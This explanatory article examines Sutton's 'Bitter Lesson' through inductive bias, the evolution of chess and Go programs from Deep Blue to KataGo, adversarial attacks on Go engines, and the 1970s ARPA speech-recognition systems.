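# General learning methods versus hand-engineered domain knowledge in AI

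## Sutton's 2019 argument and what its terms mean

The designers of an artificial intelligence program can write knowledge into it directly, such as rules of grammar, the value of a bishop in chess, or a method for finding edges in a photograph. Or they can write a procedure that discovers such things, by trying many possibilities or by learning from examples, and run it on a lot of hardware. Nearly every real program mixes the two. Researchers have argued about the right mixture for decades, and the answer affects what a research group works on for years.

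The best-known argument for letting a program make its own discoveries is *The Bitter Lesson* (2019), a short essay by Richard Sutton, a computer scientist at the University of Alberta. Sutton is one of the founders of reinforcement learning, in which a program learns by trial and error from rewards, and he won the 2024 Turing Award, computing's most prestigious prize (*Richard Sutton talks vision for superintelligence in Dertouzos Lecture on May 13*, The Tech, 2026). In the essay, he claimed that general methods that draw on computation are the most effective in the end, "and by a large margin". The title is now used as a name for that claim. Sonya Huang, who interviewed him for Sequoia Capital's *Rich Sutton and Khurram Javed*, told him it may be the phrase she hears most in her meetings.

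### The argument of the essay

Sutton reviews chess, Go, speech recognition and computer vision, and finds the same course of events in each. He condenses it into four observations:

1. AI researchers have often tried to build knowledge into their programs.
2. This always helps in the short term, and it gives the researcher personal satisfaction.
3. In the long run the improvement levels off, and the built-in knowledge "even inhibits further progress".
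4. The breakthrough eventually arrives from an opposing approach, which scales up computation by search and learning.

Built-in knowledge that levels off no longer brings gains, while knowledge that inhibits progress leaves researchers worse placed than if they had never built it in. The second claim is much stronger and needs some explanation of how this could happen. The bitterness in the title is felt by these researchers. Sutton recalls that the chess researchers who had relied on human understanding of the game "were not good losers" when a program built on massive search beat the world champion, Garry Kasparov, in 1997.

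His explanation starts from the falling cost of computation. Moore's law usually refers to the number of transistors on a chip doubling about every two years, but Sutton means the wider trend, an exponential fall in the cost of each unit of computation. If that cost halved every two years, for example, a team with a fixed budget could buy nearly three times as much computation at the end of a three-year project as at the start, 32 times as much after ten years, and about a thousand times as much after twenty. The change is easy to ignore over three years, and Sutton thinks most researchers have worked as if computation were constant, which would make human knowledge one of the only ways left to improve a program. That assumption fails over "a slightly longer time than a typical research project."

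Cheap computation alone would not give any approach an advantage. The argument also depends on methods that keep performing better as computation increases, even to very large amounts. Sutton suggests that search and learning are the two methods with this property.

None of this obliges a researcher to leave knowledge out. Sutton concedes that exploiting knowledge and exploiting computation "need not run counter to each other", and in the interview with Sequoia Capital he was more relaxed still: there is nothing wrong with prior knowledge, and a designer can put some in and let the program learn more on top. He thinks the two conflict in practice, for three reasons:

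- Time that researchers spend on one approach is time they do not spend on the other.
- People who have invested in an approach become psychologically committed to it.
- Hand-built knowledge tends to complicate a program in ways that make general methods harder to apply to it.

A large enough laboratory could get around the limits of researchers' time and commitment by running two teams. The claim that knowledge inhibits progress therefore depends heavily on the complexity that knowledge adds to the programs themselves.

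Near the end of the essay, Sutton makes a claim that does not depend on prices. He argues that the contents of minds are "tremendously, irredeemably complex", and that researchers should stop looking for simple ways to think about space, objects, multiple agents or symmetries. In his view, these all belong to the outside world, whose complexity is endless. Designers should build in only "meta-methods", procedures that can find and capture good approximations to that complexity. In a lecture at MIT in May 2026, where he also expressed doubts about large language models, he imagined a core architecture of about five pages of code and contrasted it with Windows, which would take many books to write down.

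*The human knowledge loophole in the 'bitter lesson' for LLMs*, published in ICLR Blogposts, distinguishes a "soft" reading of the essay, that approaches relying on computation have historically beaten those relying on human knowledge, from a "hard" reading, that scale is all anyone needs. Sutton's own explanation in the Sequoia interview is closer to the soft reading. He said people still need "fancy algorithms", as long as the algorithms scale with computation.

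### General methods

A *general method* is a procedure, chiefly search or learning, that works on many problems and improves as people give it more computation. (Researchers often shorten "computation" to *compute*, meaning the number of arithmetic operations that go into training or running a system.)

*Search* means trying many candidate moves, sentences or programs and keeping the best by some score. A typical chess position offers roughly 30 legal moves, so a program that looks one move ahead compares about 30 positions. Counting each side's turn as a move, it compares about 900 positions at two moves ahead and about 810,000 at four. Going from two moves to four takes about 900 times the computation but no additional knowledge of chess. The score, however, may well come from an expert's idea of what a good position looks like, so a program can use a general search method with hand-engineered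 scoring.

*Learning* means adjusting the numbers inside a program until its outputs fit a set of examples or earn more reward. With more computation, the program can work through more examples and adjust more numbers. In a game, the program can also produce its own examples by playing against itself (*self-play*). Sutton groups learning with search because both can make good use of massive amounts of computation.

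Sutton sets a strict standard for "general". He told an MIT audience that he wants to design a domain-independent agent that "contains nothing specific to the world", according to The Tech.

### Built-in knowledge and inductive bias

*Built-in knowledge* means the facts, rules, features or structure for one domain that people design into a system instead of having the system learn them. A *feature* here is a quantity, such as the direction of an edge in an image, that a program computes from the raw input and uses in its later stages in place of that input.

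Even a program without built-in domain knowledge needs assumptions to learn anything. Suppose the inputs 1, 2 and 3 have produced the outputs 1, 4 and 9. The rule "square the input" fits these data perfectly, but so do infinitely many others, such as a rule that squares every input up to 3 and returns zero for anything larger. The program therefore needs some basis other than the data for choosing among them. The computer scientist Tom Mitchell made this argument in 1980, and *AI Biases as Asymmetries* (2025) quotes his definition of bias as "any basis for choosing one generalization over another" apart from strict consistency with the training examples. This is now usually called *inductive bias*, meaning whatever makes a learning system prefer some solutions over others before it has seen any data.

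Mitchell's list of useful biases includes factual knowledge of the domain and a preference for simplicity and generality, which contains no facts about any domain. Built-in knowledge is therefore one of several sources of inductive bias, and a system can have a lot of inductive bias and very little built-in knowledge.

A bias can also be wrong. *The Technology of Outrage* (2024) gives the example of fitting a straight-line model, y = Ax + B, to data that follow y = x². Between x = 0 and x = 1, the line with the smallest average squared error is y = x − 1/6, which is too low by 1/6 at both ends and too high by 1/12 in the middle. More data will give more exact values for A and B but won't remove these errors. They are an example of an *error floor*, the error a system keeps however much data or compute it gets, because its assumptions are partly wrong. In exchange, two clean measurements are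 enough to determine the line. *On Inductive Biases for Machine Learning in Data Constrained Settings* (2023) describes this as a common tradeoff, in which the model gives up flexibility and needs fewer examples.

According to *A Primer on Bayesian Neural Networks* (2023), designers introduce inductive bias through a model's architecture, its training algorithm and what they do to the data. For example, programmers often enlarge a collection of photographs by adding rotated or zoomed copies. This requires them to know that a cat is still a cat when rotated, although a rotated 6 may be a 9.

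Convolution is hard to classify as either bias or knowledge. A convolutional neural network, a common design for images, applies the same small grid of learned numbers at every position in the picture. This builds in the assumption that a pattern means the same thing in the top left corner as in the middle, which is a fact about images, though a limited one. It is also a symmetry, and Sutton lists symmetries among the things to leave out. Yet he counts convolutional networks as a success for general methods because they use only convolution "and certain kinds of invariances". He probably means that these networks contain far less built-in knowledge than the vision programs that came before them, not that they contain none.

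### One system, taken apart

The statistician Leo Breiman worked as a consultant before he joined the Berkeley faculty. *Statistical Modeling* (Breiman, 2001) describes one of his projects, which was for the US Environmental Protection Agency. The agency sampled thousands of compounds a year and wanted to know which might be toxic. Many toxic compounds contain halogens, the family of elements that includes chlorine, so the agency funded an attempt to detect chlorine automatically from a compound's mass spectrum. A mass spectrum is a record of how often fragments of each molecular weight appear when an instrument breaks up the molecule. Trained chemists could read the spectra, but slowly, and there were not enough chemists.

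Breiman had 30,000 compounds of known structure, of which 5,000 served as a test set. Standard statistical classifiers were hard to adapt, because the length of a spectrum depends on the weight of the molecule, and the weights ran from 30 to over 10,000. The project team then studied the hallmarks of chlorine and designed 1,500 yes-or-no questions that a program could put to a spectrum of any length. (Chlorine has two common isotopes, two mass units apart and in a ratio of about three to one, so a fragment with one chlorine atom leaves a pair of peaks. A question could make use of a fact like that.)

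A decision tree algorithm then tested the questions on the training spectra, kept the one that best separated compounds with chlorine from those without, and repeated the process within each of the two groups. The finished tree was 95% accurate on both kinds of compound.

| Part of the system | Where it came from | What it is |
|---|---|---|
| The 1,500 questions | People who had studied the traces chlorine leaves | Built-in knowledge, as features |
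| The tree form and the procedure for growing it | Statisticians, for classification problems of any sort | A general method with an inductive bias |
| Which questions to ask, in what order, and what to conclude | The 25,000 training spectra | Learned |
| The restriction to chlorine | The agency's needs | Specialization |

An *end-to-end* version, trained as a single system from raw input to final answer, would not use the questions. It would receive the peaks themselves and have to learn which ones matter.

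### Knowledge, specialization and architecture

The chlorine detector contains some knowledge of chemistry, does only one job, and is structured as a tree. People often fail to distinguish these properties, so they often argue without realizing they mean different ones.

Specializing a system in a domain is different from building knowledge of that domain into it. In *AI Must Embrace Specialization via Superhuman Adaptable Intelligence*, Goldfeder, Wyder and colleagues (2026) argue for narrow systems because capacity and energy are finite, and because training on several tasks at once can make a model worse at each when the tasks compete for the same capacity. They conclude that the AI that folds our proteins should not be the one that folds our laundry. They explain that they are not rejecting Sutton's argument, and they agree that approaches that scale with computation tend to beat approaches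 based on domain knowledge. They expect that as scaling continues, designers will need to know less and less about proteins to build a system that predicts how proteins fold, but that the system will still do better if it works only on proteins.

The opposite confusion is also common. The Wikipedia article *Bitter lesson* quotes *A Generalist Agent*, a 2022 Google DeepMind paper, which restates the lesson as a claim that generic models have tended to overtake "more specialized domain-specific approaches". That wording contrasts broad systems with narrow ones, whereas Sutton contrasts what a system learns with what people build into it. A program that plays only Go, and learned it by playing against itself, is very narrow but still supports his argument.

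Choosing an architecture, such as a tree or a particular neural network design, is another separate decision. It has to be made before any learning starts, and it introduces inductive bias. Some architectures also build in facts about the domain, while others don't. Breiman's tree-growing procedure would work just as well for loan applications. But Goldfeder and colleagues credit the gains of AlphaFold, Google DeepMind's system for predicting protein structure, to task-specific training and architectural choices, so knowledge about proteins can be built into a network's architecture as well as written in a list of rules. A rough test for domain knowledge in an architecture is whether the designer would have made the same choice for an unrelated problem.

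### Earlier versions of the idea

Sutton already held a form of this view in November 2001, when he complained in a note that the field applauded complex systems that work well mainly because of "some insight the designers have had" into a particular problem (Sutton, 2001). His objection then was one of principle. He thought the goal of AI was to give systems responsibility for their own decisions and organization, so how people built a system mattered even when the hand-built version performed better. By the 2019 essay, his objection had become a claim about performance.

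Breiman's article, published the same year as Sutton's note, makes a related argument about statistics. It divides statisticians into two cultures. Those in the first, which Breiman put at 98% of the profession, assume that a particular random process generated the data, such as a linear equation plus noise, and estimate its parameters. Those in the second treat the process as unknown and look for any algorithm that predicts well on new cases. An assumed equation is a form of built-in structure, and Breiman warned that conclusions from it "are about the model's mechanism, and not about nature's mechanism". He did not object to domain knowledge itself, as the 1,500 questions show.

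In *The Unreasonable Effectiveness of Data* (2009), the Google researchers Halevy, Norvig and Pereira argued that simple models with a lot of data beat more elaborate models with less. One of their examples is a program that fills a hole in a photograph with pieces of other photographs. The same algorithm gave poor results with thousands of pictures and quite good ones with millions. They also rejected a forced choice between hand-coded grammars and word statistics. The language a system uses to represent facts is a separate decision from how it acquires them, so a system can use formal logic and still collect its facts automatically from a hundred million web pages. They thought nobody could afford to enter the facts by hand. Project Halo encoded a chemistry textbook in a form that a program could reason with, and by their account did it very well, but the work cost $10,000 a page. At that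 rate, encoding the trillion pages they estimated the web to hold would cost ten quadrillion dollars.

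## Chess and Go: from hand-written evaluation to self-play

Chess and Go are the first two examples in Sutton's essay and the easiest to check. Their rules stay fixed for decades, programs can play each other thousands of times, and the results can be put on a single scale, the *Elo* rating. A player rated 200 Elo points above an opponent has an expected score of about 76%, counting a draw as half a win. Ratings from different lists are not directly comparable, because each list sets its own zero.

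### Search and evaluation in a chess program

A traditional chess program has two main parts. The search plays out possible continuations from the current position, and the evaluation scores the position at the end of each one. A simple evaluation counts pieces, with a pawn worth one point, a knight three and a rook five. Programmers then add bonuses for things like a well-protected king. Alan Turing wrote a chess program soon after 1950, but had to execute it by hand. Each move took 15 to 30 minutes, although the program looked only two moves ahead, according to Thompson, Ge and Manso (2022) in *The Importance of (Exponentially More) Computing Power*.

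To choose a move for White, the program works backwards from the scores. It assumes Black will always pick the reply that is worst for White, and it picks the move with the best worst-case score.

Each additional turn of lookahead still multiplies the work by about 35 in an average chess position. *Alpha-beta search* reduces the work without changing the answer. Suppose the program has established that move A leaves White a pawn ahead against the best defense. It then examines move B and finds that the first reply it checks wins Black a knight. Because Black can choose that reply, move B is worse for White than move A, and the program can skip Black's other replies.

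Alpha-beta pruning saves more work when the program tries good moves first. Looking eight turns ahead without any pruning means scoring 35⁸ positions, or about 2.3 trillion. If the program always tried the best move first, alpha-beta would need to score only about 3 million. At 200 million positions a second, the full search would take about three hours and the pruned search 0.015 seconds. Even then, each additional turn multiplies the work by about six (the square root of 35), so the work still grows exponentially with depth. Programmers get closer to the ideal order with rules of thumb, such as trying captures first, so chess knowledge speeds up the search as well as making the scores more accurate.

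### Deep Blue

IBM's Deep Blue beat Kasparov in a six-game match in May 1997. It had 480 special-purpose chess processors and evaluated up to about 200 million positions a second. Sutton attributes the victory to "massive, deep search".

Michael Nielsen, who writes about science and computing, replied to Sutton by citing *Deep Blue* (2002), a paper by three of the machine's designers, Murray Campbell, Joseph Hoane and Feng-hsiung Hsu. The machine evaluated positions using roughly 8,000 features, many of which drew on deep knowledge of chess. One concerns rooks, which are stronger on a file (a column of the board) with no pawns in the way. The designers treated a pawn as only half an obstacle if it might capture an enemy pawn, since the capture would take it off the file. They considered this feature critically important in the second game of the match. Many other features came from experts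 who had analyzed the defeats of Deep Blue's predecessors.

Grandmasters also prepared Deep Blue's opening book by hand, with a chosen move for each of about 4,000 positions. An "extended book" summarized a large collection of grandmaster games and gave the search a bonus for moves that grandmasters had often played. When the bonus was unusually large, Deep Blue could play the move without searching.

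Deep Blue, the winner in 1997, contained a great deal of built-in knowledge, so Sutton's account is right only in a narrower sense. The researchers he describes wanted human understanding to replace most of the search, so that a program would look at only a few sensible moves, as people do. Deep Blue's designers used knowledge to score positions and relied on search to find the sensible moves. Their approach won, but a single match can't show how much of the program's strength came from knowledge and how much from search, because nobody replayed it with a cruder evaluation.

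Hardware did matter, since Thompson and colleagues found that chess programs gained about 240 Elo for each tenfold increase in computing power. But they also cite a study which estimated that a modern chess program could have played at Kasparov's level on one 100-megahertz personal computer from 1994, so better programs can evidently make up for having far less computing power. Nielsen's description of Deep Blue as a hybrid of deep domain knowledge and massive search fits the evidence better than Sutton's description does.

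### Go before AlphaGo

This design did not transfer to Go, in which two players take turns placing stones on a 19-by-19 board and try to surround territory. The stones are all worth the same, so a program learns very little from counting them. Go also has far more possible move sequences than chess. *Mastering the game of Go with deep neural networks and tree search* (Silver, Huang and colleagues, 2016) estimates a typical game at 150 turns with 250 legal moves per turn, compared with 80 turns and 35 moves per turn for chess. On those figures, the number of possible sequences has 360 digits in Go and 124 in chess.

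Early Go programs relied on small local searches and on hand-written patterns and rules, such as rules for judging whether a group of stones was safe. GNU Go, a later program of this kind, scored 431 Elo in a tournament that Silver and colleagues ran between Go programs.

*Monte Carlo tree search*, which dates from 2006, can judge positions without a good evaluation function. The program plays the game to the end from a position with fast, partly random moves, a process called a *rollout*, and records who won. One rollout is unreliable, but the average of thousands is a usable score. The program stores these averages in a tree and sends later rollouts towards the moves that have done well so far, so the tree grows deepest along the most promising lines. Four programs of this type scored between 1,148 and 1,929 in the same tournament. The top two, Zen and Crazy Stone, played at the level of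 strong human amateurs.

Sutton says that efforts to avoid search in Go by using human knowledge "proved irrelevant, or worse" once search worked at scale. The gap of about 1,500 Elo between GNU Go and Crazy Stone fits this claim, although Crazy Stone ran on 32 processors and GNU Go on one. But the strongest new programs still relied on human knowledge. They used features that people had designed, and they learned from expert games which moves to consider.

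### AlphaGo

In October 2015 DeepMind's AlphaGo beat the European champion, Fan Hui, by five games to none, a result that observers had thought at least a decade away. AlphaGo kept the tree search and added neural networks, which its designers trained in three steps:

1. A *policy network* learned to predict human moves from 29.4 million positions in 160,000 games between strong players on an online server. It picked the human's move 57% of the time, and the previous best was 44%.
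2. A copy of this network played against earlier versions of itself and learned to favor the moves that led to wins. It then beat the original in more than 80% of games.
3. The improved copy played itself to produce 30 million positions, each from a different game, and a *value network* learned to predict the winner from the position.

The third step took only one position per game because neighboring positions differ by a single stone but share a result, and a value network trained on whole human games had simply memorized who won.

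During a game, the search repeatedly walks down the tree from the current position. At each point it takes the move *a* with the highest value of

Q(a) + c × P(a) × √N / (1 + N(a))

Here Q(a) is the average result of the simulations that have gone through move a, and P(a) is the probability the policy network gives that move. N(a) is the number of times the search has tried move a, N is the total for all moves in the position, and c is a constant that sets how much the search explores.

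Suppose c is 1 and the search has run 100 simulations. It has tried move A 80 times, with an average result of 0.55, move B 19 times, with an average of 0.50, and a third move once. The policy network gave A a probability of 0.5 and B a probability of 0.3. A's total is 0.55 + 0.5 × 10/81, or 0.61, and B's is 0.50 + 0.3 × 10/20, or 0.65. The search tries B next, even though A has done better so far. As the counts grow, the second term shrinks and the choice depends mostly on the averages. When time runs out, the program plays the move it has tried most often.

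AlphaGo scored new positions by averaging the value network's prediction with the result of a rollout. On a single machine, it reached 2,890 Elo with both, 2,416 with rollouts alone, 2,177 with the value network alone, and 1,517 when the policy network chose moves without any search.

Human knowledge entered through both the games and the input, which was 48 grids of numbers. Most of these restated the position in a convenient form. Several gave the number of *liberties* of each group of stones, which are the empty points next to it. A group with no liberties left is captured. Two grids dealt with *ladders*, chases that can run across the whole board. These designed features helped much more in play than in predicting human moves. A network of the same size without them predicted moves almost as well, at 54.7% against 55.4%, but it won only 34% of the games when both versions used AlphaGo's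 search.

The policy network trained to imitate human games worked better inside the search than the stronger copy that had improved through self-play. Silver and colleagues suspected that this was because people consider a varied set of promising moves, while self-play concentrates on the single best one.

### AlphaGo Zero

A larger version of AlphaGo beat Lee Sedol, the winner of 18 international titles, by four games to one in March 2016. The next major step was AlphaGo Zero, which Silver, Schrittwieser and colleagues presented in *Mastering the Game of Go without Human Knowledge*. It used no human games, hand-designed features or rollouts. A single network took the stones and recent moves as input and produced both the move probabilities and the predicted winner.

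Training began with random play. The search usually finds better moves than the network's first guess, so the search can act as the network's teacher. After each batch of games, the training procedure adjusted the network to reduce

(z − v)² − π · log p

plus a small penalty on large weights. The first term compares the game's actual result, z, with the predicted result, v. The second is smallest when the network's move probabilities, p, match the proportions in which the search tried the moves, π. A better network then made the next round of searches stronger, and so on for 4.9 million games in three days. A second, larger run took 40 days and 29 million games.

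The same paper rates the versions against each other, at five seconds a move:

| Program | What people supplied beyond the rules | Elo |
|---|---|---|
| AlphaGo Fan (2015) | Human games, designed features, rollouts | 3,144 |
| AlphaGo Lee (2016) | Human games, designed features, rollouts | 3,739 |
| AlphaGo Master (January 2017) | The same, but with AlphaGo Zero's network design and self-play method | 4,858 |
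| AlphaGo Zero, 40-day run | The grid and symmetries of the board | 5,185 |
| AlphaGo Zero's network, without search | The grid and symmetries of the board | 3,055 |

After only three days of training, AlphaGo Zero won 100 games to 0 against the version of AlphaGo that had defeated Lee Sedol. This often-quoted result is a poor test of whether human knowledge was holding AlphaGo back, because AlphaGo Zero also had a better network. In a separate experiment with a fixed set of games, a newer design borrowed from image recognition added more than 600 Elo, and merging the two networks into one added about 600 more. These two changes could account for most of the 1,446-point gap in the table. Both are general improvements that a program using human games and designed features could also adopt.

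AlphaGo Master was such a program. It beat top professionals 60–0 online and, according to DeepMind (2017), also defeated Ke Jie, then the world's top-ranked player. AlphaGo Zero beat AlphaGo Master by 89 games to 11. This much fairer comparison suggests that the human material was hurting performance by then, though less than the 100–0 score implies. It still compares only two particular training runs.

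Silver and colleagues also trained an identical network only to imitate human players. It was stronger at first and always predicted human moves better, but the self-taught version overtook it within 24 hours and reached a higher peak strength.

AlphaGo Zero still had some built-in knowledge, which the paper lists. The search used the exact rules to simulate moves and score finished games, and the network's design matched the grid of the board. The designers also used the fact that rotating or reflecting a Go position doesn't change its meaning, which gave them eight versions of every position. During training, the program learned many standard human openings and tactics, then preferred some variations that were new to professionals. It learned ladders surprisingly late, although human beginners learn them early.

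### AlphaZero and MuZero

*Mastering Chess and Shogi by Self-Play with a General Reinforcement Learning Algorithm* (Silver, Hubert and colleagues, 2017) presented AlphaZero, which applied nearly the same method to Go, chess and shogi (Japanese chess). AlphaZero dropped the rotations and reflections because chess lacks those symmetries, as pawns move only forwards. It used the same network design and almost identical settings for all three games. Chess tested the method's generality because these networks suit local patterns, whereas a queen can cross the board in one move.

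In a 100-game match against Stockfish, a leading chess engine with a hand-written evaluation, AlphaZero won 28 games, drew 72 and lost none. It won 90 of 100 games against Elmo, a champion shogi program, and lost eight. In Go it beat the version of AlphaGo Zero trained for three days 60–40, a lead of about 70 Elo, without using the board's symmetries.

AlphaZero beat Stockfish at chess while examining 80,000 positions a second to Stockfish's 70 million. It evaluated each position far more slowly but far more accurately, and concentrated its search on fewer lines. The result contradicts the reading of Deep Blue's victory as evidence that more search beats more knowledge. But AlphaZero did not use less computation overall, since generating its training games took 5,000 of Google's AI chips, called TPUs. The match hardware was also unequal, with AlphaZero running on four TPUs and Stockfish on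 64 threads of ordinary processors.

Nielsen accepts AlphaZero as support for Sutton, but objects that Sutton's word "ultimately" gives no guidance about when a general method will win. He guesses, though he admits he has no evidence, that AlphaZero's approach would have lost badly to Deep Blue in 1997. He is probably right. Thompson and colleagues estimate that AlphaGo used about 7,500 times as much computing power against Lee Sedol as Deep Blue used against Kasparov, not counting training.

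*Mastering Atari, Go, Chess and Shogi by Planning with a Learned Model* (2019) describes MuZero, which also removed the rules from the search. AlphaZero's search needs an exact simulator to compute the board after each move. MuZero instead converts the current board into a list of numbers, and a learned model predicts how those numbers change with each imagined move. The numbers don't have to describe a recognizable board, as long as they lead to accurate planning. MuZero was superhuman at chess, shogi and Go, and it set a new standard on a collection of Atari video games, which have no simple set of rules for a search to use. The real games still ran under their real rules, and MuZero had to learn the consequences of moves from experience in those games.

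### KataGo and the return of Go knowledge

AlphaZero's main Go run took about 41 TPU-years, and David Wu wanted to know how much of that computation was necessary. *Accelerating Self-Play Learning in Go* (Wu, 2019) introduced KataGo, which also starts from random play and uses no human games. KataGo surpassed ELF OpenGo, Facebook's reproduction of AlphaZero, with about 1.4 GPU-years of training, compared with ELF's 74. Wu roughly estimates that KataGo's self-play needed 50 times less computation than ELF's.

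Wu then trained KataGo in runs of about two days, each with one component missing, and measured how much longer it took to reach the same strength.

| Component removed | Specific to Go? | Training needed |
|---|---|---|
| Full-length searches on only some turns, with quick ones on the rest | No | 1.37 times as much |
| Forced trials of unlikely moves, later removed from the training targets | No | 1.25 times |
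| Network layers that summarize the whole board | No | 1.60 times |
| Predicting the opponent's reply | No | 1.30 times |
| Predicting the final score and who ends up owning each point | Yes | 1.65 times |
| Go-specific inputs and shortcuts for ending games | Yes | 1.55 times |

If the effects multiply, the general improvements cut the cost of training by a factor of 3.6 and the Go-specific ones by 2.6.

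KataGo's Go-specific inputs include liberties and ladders, much like AlphaGo's, and areas that a known algorithm can prove safe. Ladders are an obvious candidate because AlphaGo Zero learned them so late. Predicting ownership helps by making the training signal more specific. AlphaZero's value prediction learns from one bit of information per game, a win or a loss, which doesn't identify a misjudged corner as the cause of a loss. KataGo also predicts the owner of every point on the board, so a mistake about the corner produces an error signal there. Wu thinks that whenever a result is the sum of smaller results, in Go or elsewhere, a program should learn to predict the smaller results too.

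These experiments measured the speed of learning over short runs, so they don't show whether a program without the Go knowledge would eventually catch up. If the price of computation halved every two years, a 2.6-fold saving would be equivalent to waiting a little under three years for cheaper hardware. Sutton would predict roughly this pattern, in which knowledge gives an advantage that cheaper hardware later makes up for. The results don't support his stronger claim that such knowledge is a hindrance. The additions are a few extra inputs and training targets, and the program can still learn from as many games as the available hardware can play.

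### Stockfish and chess without search

Stockfish went from hand-written to learned evaluation in stages. Version 12, released in September 2020, added an NNUE, a type of small neural network that Yu Nasu had designed for shogi. The network takes the locations of the pieces as input. A move changes only a few of these, so the program can update most of the calculation instead of repeating it, and an ordinary processor can still search millions of positions a second.

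The developers trained the network on scores from Stockfish's own searches, so it first learned from the hand-written evaluation with some lookahead added. For a while Stockfish used both the network and the hand-written evaluation, keeping the latter mainly for lopsided positions. In 2023 the developers deleted the hand-written evaluation but kept alpha-beta search and its many chess-specific rules for deciding which moves to examine first and which to skip.

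Leela Chess Zero, an open-source project, follows AlphaZero's method more closely than Stockfish does, with a larger network and a much smaller search. The two engines have met in most finals of the Top Chess Engine Championship since 2019, and Stockfish has won most of them. Both engines combine search with learned evaluation, which has replaced hand-written evaluation in chess. Stockfish still uses classical search, however, and AlphaZero's purer design has not replaced this hybrid of classical search and learned evaluation.

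In *Grandmaster-Level Chess Without Search* (2024), Ruoss, Delétang and colleagues at Google DeepMind trained a network with 270 million parameters on 10 million games whose positions Stockfish had scored. The network chose its moves without looking ahead and reached a rating of 2,895 in fast games against people on Lichess, which is around grandmaster level. Its training still depended on search, because Stockfish had searched the positions to produce the scores. AlphaGo Zero shows how much search can add during play, since its network was 2,130 Elo weaker without it.

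### Attacks on superhuman Go programs

An Elo rating measures average results against ordinary opponents, so it is much less useful for predicting results against an opponent that looks for one specific weakness. *Adversarial Policies Beat Superhuman Go AIs* (2022) trained a program solely to beat KataGo. The paper targeted KataGo because it was the strongest publicly available Go program, and because its improvements protected it from some weaknesses already known in similar programs.

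An attacking program trained against a fixed copy of KataGo and eventually won more than 97% of its games against KataGo at superhuman settings, though human amateurs could beat it. It won by letting KataGo surround a small group with a ring of stones, and then surrounding the ring. KataGo kept treating the ring as safe until it was too late to save it. A strong human player learned the technique and used it to beat top programs without a computer's help.

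The same attack also worked, though less often, on programs with fewer Go-specific additions than KataGo, so those additions are probably not the cause. More likely, such rings are rare in self-play, and the networks learned a way of judging groups that fails on them. A few lines of ordinary code can exactly count the liberties of a group of any shape.

KataGo's developers responded by adding hand-made positions with these rings to its training, which again brought human knowledge into the program. In *Can Go AIs Be Adversarially Robust?* (2024), Tseng, McLean and colleagues tested this defense and two others: alternating many rounds of attack and retraining, and replacing the convolutional network with a different design. Some of the defended programs resisted the original attack, but the researchers then trained new attackers that beat every one of them. Most of the new attacks that worked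 reliably were variations on the same ring.

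## Speech recognition: from phonetic rules to networks trained on audio

Speech recognition is the third example in Sutton's essay *The Bitter Lesson*, and his account of it is the least accurate. He describes a competition in the 1970s between systems that used human knowledge of words, phonemes (the distinct sounds of a language) and the vocal tract, and newer statistical systems that "did much more computation". The statistical systems did win, as he writes, but about ten years later. The winner in 1976 relied on hand-built knowledge of grammar and pronunciation and needed less computation than its rivals.

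### The ARPA project and Hearsay-II

In 1971 the US Defense Department's research agency, ARPA (now DARPA), started a five-year project on speech understanding. The goal was a system that, by 1976, would accept connected speech from many cooperative speakers in a quiet room, with a vocabulary of 1,000 words and a semantic error below 10%. Semantic error is the share of sentences whose meaning the system gets wrong, so a dropped "the" doesn't necessarily count. A study group under Allen Newell, one of the founders of AI, recommended using many more sources of knowledge. *A Historical Perspective of Speech Recognition* (Huang, Baker and Reddy, 2014) lists the group's six levels of knowledge, which run from raw acoustics to meaning.

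Hearsay-II, from Carnegie Mellon University, followed this advice closely. *The Hearsay-II Speech-Understanding System*, by Erman, Hayes-Roth and colleagues, describes a set of independent programs called knowledge sources, each containing knowledge about one aspect of speech, such as syllables or grammar. The programs communicated only through a shared store of guesses called the *blackboard*, and a scheduler repeatedly ran whichever program looked most useful.

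The system answered questions about a collection of computer science abstracts. Its grammar had categories like "author" and "year" instead of "noun", so it also contained knowledge about what people ask a library. This is how it handled "Are any by Feigenbaum and Feldman?":

1. One knowledge source cut the 2.25-second recording into segments and compared each with 98 stored speech sounds.
2. Others grouped the segments into syllables and looked up words that contain them. They proposed 90 words, and only four were right: "are", "by", "and" and "Feldman".
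3. Another assembled four fragments to build on: "are", "and Feldman", "eight" and "Shaw and Marvin".
4. The grammar allowed 292 words after "are". The sound ruled out 277 of them, but the best of the rest was "Reddy", with a score of 85 out of 100. The correct word, "any", scored 65.
5. The scheduler moved to the end of the sentence. "Feigenbaum" fitted best before "and Feldman", ahead of "Weizenbaum", and "by" fitted best before "Feigenbaum".
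6. "Any" also fitted before "by". The blackboard already held the fragment "are any", so the program merged the two fragments into a complete sentence.
7. The program tried other openings, such as "are Reddy cited by", found nothing better and stopped. A last knowledge source turned the sentence into a command to keep only articles by those two authors.

The grammar and the clearer end of the sentence made up for a bad guess near the start, as the designers had intended. Hearsay-II was partly hand-written, but it learned the probabilities in its syllable rules from recordings that people had divided and labeled.

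### Harpy's victory in 1976

Bruce Lowerre designed Harpy at the same university after comparing two earlier systems there, Hearsay-I and Dragon, as he explains in his thesis, *The Harpy speech recognition system* (1976). Of the two, only Dragon was statistical. Baker, in *Stochastic Modeling as a Means of Automatic Speech Recognition*, treated recognition as a search for the most probable words given the sound, and put all of Dragon's knowledge into one probabilistic network. Lowerre kept the single network but dropped the probabilities of moving from one state to the next.

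A compiler turned Harpy's hand-written grammar into a network of all the sentences the grammar allowed. It then replaced each word with a graph of the word's possible pronunciations and applied rules for how sounds change where two words meet. The finished network had 15,000 nodes and took 13 hours of computer time to produce. Any path through it from start to finish was a sequence of speech sounds that formed an allowed sentence.

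To recognize a sentence, Harpy worked through the sound from left to right and followed many paths at once. After each segment it dropped every path whose score was too far below the best, a method called *beam search*. Beam search keeps many paths where the sound is ambiguous and few where it is clear. Harpy typically had to compare only about 3% of the nodes with the sound.

These are the official results from September 1976, as Erman and colleagues reproduce them:

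| System | Words the grammar allows next, on average | Test sentences | Semantic error | Instructions per second of speech |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| Harpy | 33 | 184 | 5% | 28 million |
| Hearsay-II | 33 and 46 (two grammars) | 22 | 9% and 26% | 85 million |
| HWIM (Bolt Beranek and Newman) | 196 | 124 | 56% | 500 million |
| SDC (System Development Corporation) | 105 | 54 | 76% | 92 million |

HWIM and the SDC system had much harder grammars, so their scores are weak evidence about their designs. Harpy and Hearsay-II are comparable because they had the same task and the same first stages of sound analysis. But a 9% error rate on 22 sentences is only two errors, so Harpy's four-point lead could be luck. Its advantage in computation is much clearer.

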